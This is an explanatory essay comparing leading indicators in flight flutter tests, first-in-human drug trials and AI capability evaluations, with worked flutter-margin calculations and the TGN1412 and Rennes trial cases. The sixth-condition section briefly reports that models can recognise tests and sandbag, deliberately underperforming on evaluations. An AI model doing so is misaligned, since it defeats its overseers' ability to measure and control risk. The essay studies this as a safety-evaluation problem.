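# Hazards that cannot be observed when an AI capability is gained

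## What makes a warning sign a leading indicator?

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before harm occurs, early enough for someone to act on it. Flight-test teams and clinical researchers depend on leading indicators because they deliberately raise a risk in planned steps. A flight-test team flies a new aircraft a little faster each time, and doctors in a first-in-human drug trial give each group of volunteers a larger dose than the last. Readings from each step inform the decision whether to take the next one. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also move in steps and test before they go ahead, but their tests produce a different kind of evidence.

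In 1979 and 1980, NASA flew a KC-135, a four-engine military jet, to study winglets, which are small upright surfaces at the wingtips (NASA, *KC-135A in flight*, 2009). One danger in such flights is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy the aircraft's structure within seconds. The pilot moved the controls sharply to make the structure vibrate, and engineers estimated the damping, which is how fast the vibration died away. Flutter begins when damping reaches zero. As the aircraft flew faster, two vibrations of slightly different frequency began to couple and the damping fell, until it was no longer safe to continue. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, judges that the team had adequate warning, mainly because the damping fell gradually.

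Suppose instead that an AI developer tests a new model for the ability to help someone break into computer networks, and the model fails every task. Nothing in this result corresponds to falling damping. The model may need years of further research to gain the ability, or it may need only a better prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves the model can do at least that much, but a failure on its own is not strong evidence that it cannot.

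### When a hazard begins, shows and does harm

Three moments matter in any such test. An aircraft, a patient or an AI model gains a hazard when the harm first becomes possible. The hazard becomes observable when someone has a test that would reveal it. The hazard can do harm once it reaches a person or thing it could damage.

In a flight test these moments may be only seconds apart. The aircraft gains the hazard at the airspeed where damping reaches zero, sensors register the growing vibration almost at once, and a wing or tail may break soon afterwards. Nobody can count on reacting in time, so the useful warning comes from lower speeds, where the damping is falling but still positive and the hazard does not yet exist. In the usual arrangement, as Kehoe describes it, the aircraft transmits its sensor readings to the ground, where computers estimate the damping in near-real time and a test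 director in contact with the crew decides whether they may fly faster.

In a drug trial, the hazard, the measured exposure and the harm can come at different times. The hazard begins when a volunteer takes the dose. Blood samples over the following hours show the exposure, which is how much of the drug is in the body over time. Harm may follow within minutes, as in a severe allergic reaction, or only after weeks, as with some liver injuries. Doctors cannot take back a swallowed dose, but they can withhold the next one and make the next group wait. If the wait is too short, new volunteers will receive a larger dose before the harm from the smaller one has appeared.

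The moments are harder to date for an AI model because developers build it in stages, and most stages can add capabilities.

### How an AI model comes to be

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a base model. They first gather and clean a very large collection of text, images and other data. In the first large training run, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. As it does, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but needs more work before it suits any particular use.

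Post-training is all the training after that first run. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on selected examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not, for instance by automatically checking answers to mathematical problems. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

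Developers then build the model into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Many systems also include scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools, retry and work in many steps. With scaffolding, a model that could otherwise only describe how to repair a program can open the files, edit them, run the program and try again.

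Release is the last step, when a developer may offer the model to customers only through its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and whoever holds them can train the model further. A model that stays on the company's servers also keeps changing, because developers fine-tune it again and connect it to new sources of information.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A developer who tested only the base model would miss much of what the finished system can do.

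### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability is anything a model can do when used in some way, even if no one has yet seen it do so. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, since the real activity would often be illegal or unsafe. For example, testers may ask a model to find the fault in a virology experiment, rather than to help someone release a pathogen, and compare its answers with those of trained specialists.

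The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, describes the assessment methods in use in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The cheapest method compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. A more direct method tests whether the model removes an obstacle that stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The most realistic and most expensive method simulates a large part of an attack. For example, researchers might give novices a harmless sequence of laboratory steps, let only half the novices use the model, and compare how many in each half succeed.

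A large part of an evaluator's job is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, examples, tools, extra computation or further training. Some developers keep a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions just for testing, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators elicit from a model and the better performance someone elicits later. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which new scaffolding let OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploit 71% of software flaws of a certain type, up from 5%.

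In an AI model, the three moments may not coincide. The model gains the hazard during training or when someone gives it a new tool. The hazard becomes observable when someone finds the prompt or scaffolding that brings out the capability, which the Frontier Model Forum expects may not happen until months after launch. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that unexpected capabilities often become known only after developers have built and deployed a system.

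Harm can come before any other sign of a capability. A criminal who discovers a capability before the developer does has no reason to announce it, so the first sign may be the damage. Harm can also occur before a model is released. An intruder could steal the weights during training, and Barnett and Thiergart add that a company's internal use of a powerful, misaligned model could lead to loss of control.

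Even the moment when a model gains a capability can be uncertain. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates post-training that makes an already accessible behaviour more likely from post-training that expands what the model can reach. If a model fails a test in March and passes it in June after more training, the training may have only brought out an existing ability, in which case the hazard was there in March and the testers missed it. Or it may have added the ability, in which case the March result was correct but is now out of date. The two test scores can't show which happened, which matters because testers would address a missed ability with better elicitation and a new one with more frequent testing.

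### Six conditions

Safety professionals use the phrase "leading indicator" to mean several things. OSHA's *Leading Indicators*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, uses it for forward-looking measures of how well an employer's safety activities are working. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the British regulator's guide for chemical plants and similar sites, uses it for routine checks that key safety tasks are taking place as intended. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, showed that the British guide uses the phrase inconsistently. Under the guide's formal definition, an alarm that fails during a routine test is a leading indicator, but where the guide separates inputs from outcomes, the same failure is a lagging indicator, a sign that something has already gone wrong.

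The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, uses "leading indicators" in another sense, to mean quick measurements, such as benchmark scores during training, that help a company identify which models need fuller testing. These measurements come before the longer tests, but that doesn't mean they come before harm.

Go-ahead decisions need a narrower meaning of "leading indicator". Hopkins points out that a plant can complete every inspection on schedule and still have equipment that fails the inspections. The person deciding needs a reading that changes as the harm gets closer and shows, at least roughly, how close it is. The six conditions below define such a reading. They are meant for comparing flutter, drugs and AI, and are not an official standard.

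1. Someone can measure the sign at the present step. A driver reads the fuel gauge while there is still fuel in the tank. If a quantity appears only at the dangerous speed, dose or level of capability, the team has to take the dangerous step in order to see it.

2. The sign changes early enough to act. A smoke alarm saves lives because smoke usually reaches it while people can still walk out. How early is early enough depends on how often someone looks and how long the response takes. HSE warns that audits can be too infrequent to detect rapid change. In AI the test itself takes time. By the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, checking whether a model removes an attacker's main obstacles can take anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a level of concern.

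3. A tested theory or a record ties the sign to the harm. Sailors trust a falling barometer because physics explains it and long records of storms bear it out. Disasters are usually too rare to count, so engineers have to count more frequent events that come before them, and they can pick the wrong ones. Hopkins describes the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable record on injuries that cost working time while it managed its major hazards poorly. Injury figures mostly reflect falls, trips and the like, and they reveal little about the risk of an explosion. A record can also mislead through hindsight. Hopkins cites research that found warning signs before virtually every major accident, but a study that starts from accidents cannot show how often the same signs appeared and nothing followed.

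4. Testers know the value at which harm begins, or can at least put a bound on it. The pressure gauge on a boiler has a red line because engineers have worked out what the vessel can bear. Without the line, the operator could see the pressure rising but not how much room remained. An exact figure is unnecessary. If engineers know only that the vessel holds up to a certain pressure, they can set the line below that and keep a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level at which they act and the level at which they think danger begins.

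5. The reading still holds after the test. A motorist who measures the tread on a tyre today can rely on the figure for some weeks, since rubber wears slowly and in one direction. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave room in their results for better elicitation techniques, treat the results as valid for a limited time, or do both. Outsiders keep improving those techniques, often rapidly after a new model appears.

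6. The reading does not depend on the tester's skill or on how the thing tested responds to being tested. A bathroom scale shows the same weight whoever reads it. Blood pressure is less obliging: a nurse who picks the wrong size of cuff gets a wrong figure, and in some patients the pressure rises merely because a doctor is taking it. Both problems occur with AI models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared different scaffolds on a common set of tasks, concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. That opens the way to strategic underperformance, also called sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could because of what the result would lead to.

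## How does a flight test measure its distance from flutter?

Engineers do not know in advance the exact speed at which a new aircraft will flutter, so they estimate it from how the structure vibrates at speeds the aircraft has reached. They extend the trend in those measurements to the speed at which damping would fall to zero. The estimate can be right to within a knot or badly wrong, depending mostly on how close the aircraft already is to flutter.

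### How a wing takes energy from the air

A wing can vibrate in several patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. In bending, the wingtip moves up and down, while in twisting, the front edge rises as the rear edge drops. If the wing is knocked while the aircraft is on the ground, friction inside the structure soon stops both vibrations.

In flight, the two modes affect each other through the air. When the wing twists, it meets the airflow at a different angle, and the resulting change in lift bends it. The aerodynamic forces grow with speed and shift the frequencies of the modes, often towards each other. When the frequencies nearly match, the wing can start to oscillate with its front edge pointing up as it rises and down as it falls. The air then pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy on every cycle.

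While damping is positive, the vibration loses more energy than the air supplies. At the speed where damping reaches zero, the two are equal and the vibration stays the same size. Slightly above that speed, each swing is larger than the last.

*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) records this sequence on a small NASA research aircraft whose control system could suppress flutter. The bending of the wings coupled with the pitching of the whole aircraft. By about 100 knots the frequencies of the two modes were close together, and beyond that one mode gained damping while the other lost it. The weakening mode's damping reached zero at about 111 knots with little fuel on board and at about 114 knots with more. To see how the aircraft behaved without its control system, the team froze the control surfaces for a few swings at a time. At 2 knots past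 the start of flutter, the motion was approaching the test limits by the third swing.

An aircraft without such a control system may not survive flutter. A photograph in NASA's *Firebee Drone* shows severe flutter at the wingtip of a research drone on 12 June 1980. Moments later the right wing failed and the drone crashed.

### What happens at one test point

Before the first flight, engineers calculate the aircraft's modes, check them by shaking the aircraft on the ground, and choose a series of increasing speeds. Each speed is a test point, where the team works through the same steps:

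1. The pilot holds a steady speed and altitude.
2. The pilot or an on-board device makes the structure vibrate. A pilot can kick the rudder pedals or knock the control stick. Some aircraft carry oscillating vanes or moving weights for the purpose.
3. Computers estimate the frequency and damping of each important mode from the sensor signals. If each swing is about 9% smaller than the one before, the damping ratio is 0.015. At a ratio of 1, the structure would return to rest without swinging at all.
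4. Engineers plot the new values beside those from lower speeds and extend the curve to the next planned speed.
5. The test director decides whether to go on, repeat the point or stop.

For the last step, the X-56A team required a damping ratio above 0.04 with the control system working. At a ratio of 0.04, each swing is about 22% smaller than the one before. The team raised the speed 10 knots at a time, then 5 knots at a time once the predicted flutter speed was within 10 knots.

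The second step causes more trouble than one might expect. Kehoe describes a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, whose 1986 flutter tests used only control pulses and ordinary turbulence to shake it. No flutter occurred. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail booms oscillated violently, because the weather shook the aircraft harder than the testers had. In a 1950s test, rudder pulses produced no flutter in a tail fin at one speed, but small rockets set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. Similarly, an AI model can look safe because nobody has probed it hard enough.

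Weak shaking also makes the damping estimates scatter, and they often fall below the true value. Teams can partly compensate by recording for longer. According to *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026), a presentation from the European Union's aviation safety agency, one method needs several minutes of turbulence data to measure damping precisely enough.

The fourth step assumes that the damping will keep changing as it has so far. Kehoe calls this assumption questionable because real damping trends can bend. Still, it has worked well in some cases. An F-16 fighter carrying a certain load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks develops a vibration that stops growing at a limited size, so a crew could safely fly it to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier readings predicted roughly the speed at which damping reached zero.

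In the practice Kehoe describes, no computer estimates the aircraft's damping while it accelerates between test points. Engineers instead watch the raw sensor traces and rely on experience. Kehoe considers this phase the most critical part of the procedure.

### From damping to a flutter margin

An engineer who extrapolates only the damping leaves out the other half of the mechanism, the converging frequencies. In 1964 N. H. Zimmerman and J. T. Weissenburger published a measure that combines the two, now known as the Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin. It applies to two modes that may couple. Their frequencies are ω₁ and ω₂, in radians per second (cycles per second multiplied by 2π). Their decay rates, β₁ and β₂, express how fast each vibration shrinks. The margin F is

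F = A² + B − C²

where

A = (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2

B = 4β₁β₂ × [(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + (β₁ + β₂)²/2]

C = [(β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)] × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₁ + β₂)²/2

The formula comes from a standard mathematical test of whether a vibrating system is stable. F is positive as long as both vibrations die away.

F is zero at flutter, when one of the modes has lost its damping. If it is the first mode, then β₁ = 0, and B is zero because it contains β₁ as a factor. The fraction at the start of C becomes β₂/β₂, which is 1. A and C then both equal (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + β₂²/2, so their squares cancel and F = 0. If the second mode loses its damping instead, the fraction becomes −1 and C equals −A, so the squares cancel again.

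F by itself is not yet a distance. To turn it into one, engineers need to know how it changes with dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density multiplied by the square of the speed. Under the theory's assumptions, F follows a quadratic curve:

F = f₀ + f₁q + f₂q²

Here q is the dynamic pressure, and f₀, f₁ and f₂ are constants that engineers fit to the measurements. Flutter should begin where the curve reaches zero.

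Take an invented aircraft, with F scaled so that the first reading is 100. At dynamic pressures of 10, 15 and 20 (in any unit), the margin reads 100, 84 and 60. After two test points the engineers can draw only a straight line. F has fallen by 16 over 5 units of pressure, and at that rate it would reach zero at about 41. The third reading shows that the fall is getting steeper, since F has now dropped by 24 over the same interval. The quadratic through all three readings is

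F = 108 + 0.8q − 0.16q²

and it reaches zero at about 28.6. Because dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed, the straight line put the flutter speed about 20% too high, if the curve is right.

The fitted curve is very sensitive to errors in the data. If noise had changed the third reading to 72, the curve would have flattened and then risen without reaching zero, and the engineers would have had no predicted flutter speed.

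### Five methods on a wing built to break

Crews normally stop before flutter, so most flight tests cannot show whether a prediction was right. NASA built the Aerostructures Test Wing to be flown until it fluttered, so that predictions could be checked. The wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and flew attached to an F-15 fighter. Its builders used fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre so that the broken pieces would not damage the F-15.

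*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) used the data to compare five ways of predicting flutter. In its final form, the wing made four flights with 21 test points. At each point, the team recorded the wing's response to turbulence for 30 seconds, then shook it for 60 seconds using surface patches that flex when electricity passes through them. On the last flight, the wing broke up at Mach 0.83 (83% of the speed of sound) and 10,000 feet. Its equivalent airspeed, the speed that would produce the same dynamic pressure at sea level, was about 460 knots.

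The damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, which was three-quarters of the wing's flutter speed and 58% of its dynamic pressure at flutter. NASA Tech Briefs (2003) reports that the wing later went from stable to unstable in 5 seconds, during a slow acceleration from Mach 0.825 to 0.830. The boom attached to the wing and about 30% of the wing came off.

Four of the methods use only flight data. The first extrapolates the damping. The second, the envelope function, tracks the shape of the vibration as it dies away, without calculating the damping. The third is the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin. The fourth fits a statistical model called ARMA to the wing's response to turbulence.

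The fifth method, the flutterometer, starts from a computer model of the wing (Lind, 2003, *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*). At each test point, the program compares the measured response with the model's prediction and allows for enough error in the model to cover the difference. It then looks for the lowest speed at which flutter would be possible with errors of that size, which is a deliberately worst-case estimate.

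Lind first applied each method to one Mach number at a time, using readings from three altitudes. These were the predicted flutter speeds, in feet per second of actual flight speed:

| Mach number | Damping | Envelope function | Flutter margin | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 732 | none | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | 696 | none | 715 | 697 | 705 |
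| 0.65 | none | none | none | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | none | none | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | none | 837 | 843 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 884 | 870 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

"None" means that the method gave a negative or imaginary speed, which can happen when a fitted curve never reaches zero in the right place. The flutter margin gave no usable prediction until Mach 0.75, but at Mach 0.80 it was only 1 foot per second off. The other three data-based methods were also close by then, but they erred on the dangerous side, predicting flutter at speeds 11 to 15 feet per second too high.

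Poor data explains many of the failures at low speed. The bending mode responded so weakly at some test points that only 15 of the 21 gave a usable damping value. Fitting the curve takes three good readings, and the low Mach numbers had at most two. The flutter margin also uses the frequencies, which could give it an advantage over damping alone, but on this wing the frequencies did not visibly converge until very close to flutter.

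The flutterometer's predictions look steady, and all were too low, by 8 to 19 feet per second. However, the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8. The reference speeds in the other rows come from a model and assumptions about the wing, so those rows partly compare one calculation with another.

Lind then combined readings from all Mach numbers to predict the flutter speed at 10,000 feet. With readings only from below 350 knots, the four data-based methods gave scattered predictions with no reliable trend. As readings from higher speeds were added, all four converged on about 460 knots. The flutterometer's estimate was conservative after the first test point, dropped slightly after the second, and then did not change. It never converged on the true speed because this version did not use the new data to improve its underlying model.

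Lind suggests using the flutterometer at low speeds, where the other methods are unreliable, and relying more on the flight data as the aircraft nears the predicted flutter speed. This order matters because a team that waits for an accurate estimate must fly close to flutter to get it. Engineers in the test wing's control room used damping as their main guide. They deliberately flew past the flutterometer's limit to find out how conservative it was, which was reasonable because the F-15 could safely lose the wing.

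The model also has weaknesses. The engineers had to abandon their first computer model of the wing's structure because small changes in mass caused very large changes in the predicted flutter speed. They replaced it with a model based on frequencies and vibration patterns from ground tests.

The X-56A flights gave a similar result for the flutter margin on a complete aircraft. Schaefer and colleagues report that early predictions were far off because they depended on a long extrapolation from low speeds. By the time the aircraft was 10 knots from flutter, the prediction was within 1 knot.

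### The margin that certification requires

Aircraft makers have to show that the flutter speed lies beyond any speed the aircraft should reach, but they do not have to find it. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets out the requirement that large aircraft in normal conditions be free from flutter up to 15% above their design dive speed, the highest speed they are designed for. The US rules of the 1940s used a 20% margin. According to Garcia, Europe now also uses 15% for large aircraft, and 20% for general aviation, which mostly means light aircraft.

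A 15% margin in speed is a margin of about 32% in dynamic pressure. The invented aircraft flutters at a dynamic pressure of 28.6, so its design dive speed could correspond to a dynamic pressure of at most 21.6. If its makers had believed the straight-line estimate of 41, they could have applied the 15% margin and still set the dive speed beyond the real flutter point.

Test crews normally fly only up to a demonstrated dive speed, and the makers cover the rest of the margin with calculations supported by ground and wind-tunnel tests. The FAA sets no minimum damping for the flight test itself, but it asks the makers to look for a clear trend of damping against speed and to show that damping does not drop sharply near the dive speed. If they cannot find a clear trend, they should fly enough test points to be confident that no adverse trend exists.

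### Flutter with little warning

Kehoe doubts that current methods can predict a sudden loss of damping between two test points in time to avoid flutter. Something close to this happened to the E-6, a US Navy aircraft that Boeing developed from its 707 airliner. In the talk *The E 6 Program Taught Me the Realities of Flight Test*, test pilot Whites recalls the flight of 16 February 1989. Earlier flutter tests had found no problems, and some of the team questioned whether they needed another. The team went ahead because some of the skin panels would not last as long as planned, and the engineers wanted to be sure that the aircraft's damping was still adequate.

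Everything went well until the last test point of the day, at 460 knots, about Mach 0.89 and 15,000 feet. Whites kicked the rudder, and the shaking that followed knocked out the radio link to the ground, so the recording of the tail's motion goes flat after about 2.75 seconds. The aircraft had lost large parts of its tail fin and rudder. It seemed to handle normally at first, but on the way in to land it would not hold a heading, and Whites had to abandon the first approach and come in faster on the second.

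Boeing's engineers later studied the data and could not find a mechanism for the event. The harm occurred at a planned test point, during a routine control input, with an experienced crew flying and staff watching from a control room. The team had followed the usual steps and had seen no reason in the readings to stop.

### How flutter margins score on the six conditions

1. *Someone can measure the sign at the present step.* Flutter margins meet this condition. Engineers can estimate damping and frequency at safe speeds, provided that they shake the structure hard enough. At the test wing's lower speeds they often could not get a clear response.

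2. *The sign changes early enough to act.* This is the weakest point, and flutter margins meet the condition only in part. The KC-135's damping fell gradually and the crew stopped in time. The test wing's damping gave no warning over the first three-quarters of its speed range, and the E-6 crew had none that they could use. Small speed steps help when the trend is gradual, but they cannot guarantee a warning when it is not.

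3. *A tested theory or a record ties the sign to the harm.* Flutter margins meet this condition well. Zero damping is the start of flutter by definition, and both the test wing and the X-56A reached it in flight. The Zimmerman–Weissenburger formula is narrower, since it assumes that two modes are responsible. Later researchers extended it to one and three.

4. *Testers know the value at which harm begins.* They do, and exactly: it is zero, for damping and for F. They do not know the speed at which the reading will get there, which is why the certification rules add a safety margin.

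5. *The reading still holds after the test.* It holds for as long as the aircraft stays the same. Garcia lists worn hinges, loose balance weights and thick paint on control surfaces among the causes of flutter problems in light aircraft. In 2006 a prototype of the Grob SPn business jet crashed after flutter broke up its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. AIN (2010) reports that the investigators did not establish what caused the flutter, but considered a balance weight added to the elevator a possible culprit. Makers can manage this risk because they know which changes matter, and can repeat the analysis or the test when they make one.

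6. *The reading does not depend on the tester's skill or on how the thing tested responds to being tested.* Skill does matter. Different ways of shaking the same aircraft give different damping values, and five methods gave five answers for the same wing. But flutter margins meet the second half of the condition in full, since a wing given the same shake at the same speed vibrates in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

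## What do drug levels in the blood reveal, and what do they miss?

Researchers in a first-in-human trial measure how much of the drug is in volunteers' blood. They aren't measuring the hazard directly, as flight-test engineers do when they measure damping, because whether the drug does harm depends on how the body responds to it.

### Peak, area and half-life

In 2015, a clinic in Rennes, France, began giving healthy volunteers BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller. Six of them each took a single 100 mg dose, and staff then drew blood at intervals. *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (Rocha, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports the results using three standard measures.

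The peak concentration, written Cmax, is the highest level the drug reaches in the blood. After the 100 mg dose, it averaged 1,772 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per millilitre, and volunteers typically reached it about two hours after taking the drug.

Researchers plot a drug's concentration in the blood against time and measure the area under the curve, or AUC, which reflects both how high the level is and how long it lasts. A steady 100 nanograms per millilitre for 10 hours would give an AUC of 1,000, and the 100 mg dose gave about 23,000. Two drugs can have the same peak and very different AUCs if one leaves the blood faster.

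The half-life, the time the concentration takes to fall by half, was about 9 hours at this dose. Researchers use it to work out how much of one dose will still be in the blood when the next is given.

Researchers also check whether exposure rises in proportion to the dose. If doubling the dose doubles the AUC, the relationship is linear, and they can predict exposure at the next dose from exposure at the last one. The relationship becomes non-linear when the body cannot remove the drug any faster, and a modest increase in dose can then cause a large increase in exposure. The liver clears alcohol at a nearly constant rate, for example, so extra drinks raise a person's exposure more than proportionally.

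### Where the first dose comes from

Before anyone has taken a drug, researchers have only animal and laboratory results to go on. One starting point is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the animals in a study showed no harmful effect. This level depends on how long the study lasts. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), an inquiry by independent experts for the French medicines agency, gives the NOAEL for BIA 10-2474 in rats as 30 mg per kilogram of body weight a day over four weeks, but only 10 mg over three months. Adjusted for body size, the lower figure corresponds to about 100 mg a day for a person. The first volunteers took 0.25 mg, one four-hundredth of that.

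The other starting point is the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Researchers estimate it from how strongly the drug binds to its target and how it affects human and animal cells. The two approaches can lead to very different doses. In the Rennes volunteers, even 0.25 mg, a tiny dose compared with the NOAEL, blocked more than half the activity of the drug's target enzyme in white blood cells.

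The main European guidance is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017). It recommends that sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, start healthy volunteers below the exposure at which the drug is expected to have its intended effect, unless they can justify a higher dose. Sponsors then reduce the dose further by a safety factor, which should be larger if, for example, the drug is very new or its effects increase steeply with dose.

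Sponsors must also set a maximum exposure in advance. For healthy volunteers, this maximum should generally stay within the range where the drug has its intended effect. Once a dose blocks the target completely, a larger dose can't increase that effect but can still do harm.

### One dose step under the European guideline

EMA issued its first guideline after a disastrous 2006 trial in London and revised it after the Rennes trial. The revision took effect in February 2018, and EMA's web page for the guideline, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*, still listed it as the current version in August 2026.

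Suppose eight volunteers are due to move to a new dose, with six taking the drug and two a placebo. One volunteer takes the drug first. A second may take the placebo at the same time, so that neither the volunteers nor the staff need to know who received which. The other six wait until the researchers have reviewed the results from the first two. How long they wait depends on how quickly the drug acts and how much the researchers know about it.

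Once the whole group has taken the dose, staff collect blood samples, examine the volunteers and record any symptoms. The next group cannot start until the researchers have reviewed these results. They also recheck all the earlier groups, because an effect may appear after the decision to continue. In an example from EMA, a trial requires 48 hours of safety data, and something significant happens to a volunteer on the seventh day.

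Researchers must specify in the trial plan, in advance, what will stop the dosing. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious adverse reaction, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. A reaction counts if the drug is at least a possible cause. There should generally be a limit on exposure too, and researchers must compare it with the highest level in any individual, because individuals can differ widely from the average. Among the Rennes volunteers who took a single 40 mg dose, the standard deviation of the AUC was nearly half the mean.

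If a dose meets a stopping rule for escalation, the researchers cannot repeat it. They may extend the review period if the plan allows, but they need formal approval to shorten it.

### TGN1412 and the missing monkey cells

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received infusions of TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It stimulates T cells, a type of white blood cell. Within 90 minutes all six had a severe inflammatory reaction because their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

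The men received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, a small fraction of a dose that had seemed harmless in monkeys. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* gives a likely reason for the difference. The antibody acts on CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, and the human T cells that react most strongly are effector memory cells, which develop after infections. In macaques, these cells lose CD28 as they mature, so the antibody cannot act on them. Laboratory mice and rats live in such clean conditions that they never develop these cells.

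That explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of antibody design, adds that the antibody also has to engage receptors on other cells, and that researchers seem to have underestimated this. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, notes that the monkeys did release low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution.

A starting dose based on the MABEL would have been much lower. After the trial, an expert group calculated that the first dose would have occupied about 86% to 91% of the CD28 receptors. A later laboratory measurement gave a figure of 45% to 80%, which is still far from a minimal effect.

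No one could have foreseen the danger by measuring the drug in the men's blood. No person had received a lower dose for comparison, and a correct reading would have shown only that the men had received the intended dose. Treating one man and waiting a few hours would have helped far more, because it could have spared the other five.

### The fifth day in Rennes

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. After the single doses, successive new groups took 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg of the drug daily for 10 days, and nobody had a serious reaction.

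The 50 mg group began on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. The next morning, before the hospital's brain scan results were in, the clinic gave the other five volunteers on the drug their sixth dose. The first volunteer died, and four of the other five also developed neurological symptoms, including severe headache, poor coordination and memory problems.

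The drug levels had given no reason to expect this. With a half-life of 9 hours, the 24 hours between doses are about 2.67 half-lives, and the fraction of a dose still in the blood at the end is

0.5^2.67 ≈ 0.16

Each new dose adds to what remains of the earlier ones, so the peak after many doses, compared with the peak after one, is

1 + 0.16 + 0.16² + … = 1/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.19

The peak blood level almost stops rising by the third dose, so daily doses of 50 mg should have produced about the same peak as a single dose of 60 mg. Six volunteers had already tolerated a single dose of 100 mg.

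The measurements broadly agree. In the groups on lower doses, Rocha and colleagues found that the peak rose by an average factor of 1.24 over the 10 days and the AUC by 1.44. Applying these factors to the first-day readings of the 50 mg group gives the estimates in the last column:

| | Single dose of 100 mg | 20 mg daily, day 10 | 50 mg daily, about day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (nanograms per millilitre) | 1,772 | 396 | about 830 |
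| AUC per dose (nanogram-hours per millilitre) | about 23,000 | 4,651 | about 11,200 |
| Total drug taken (mg) | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| Serious reactions | none | none | five of six volunteers |

The 50 mg group had about half the exposure that the 100 mg group had tolerated, measured either by peak blood level or by area under the concentration-time curve (AUC). Rocha and colleagues put it at around two-thirds in their text, but their tables support the lower figure.

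### Did the drug build up?

The French experts suspected that the relationship between dose and exposure had become non-linear. The half-life lengthened as doses increased, and the AUC rose faster than the dose. In the 50 mg group, the level left in the blood before each new dose was still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth doses. The experts thought it likely that the body's means of removing the drug became saturated somewhere between 40 and 100 mg, and that the drug gradually accumulated in the brain.

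The full data do not support saturation in that range. The 100 mg single dose was 2.5 times the 40 mg dose and produced 2.6 times the AUC. Rocha and colleagues also fitted a curve to all the single doses. For the AUC, the exponent was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.21), where 1 means exact proportionality to dose.

Bial, the drug's maker, paid for this study and employed several of its authors. The published tables partly support the experts' view. The AUC per milligram was about 150 after a 5 mg dose, 208 after 20 mg and 232 after 100 mg, so exposure grew somewhat faster than the dose, but mostly at doses below the suspected range.

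A departure from linearity would matter only if it were large. Daily 50 mg doses would build up to the peak of a single 100 mg dose only if the half-life were at least 24 hours, but the longest average half-life that Rocha and colleagues report is 10.2 hours. Blood samples cannot rule out the experts' other suggestion, that the drug accumulates in the brain.

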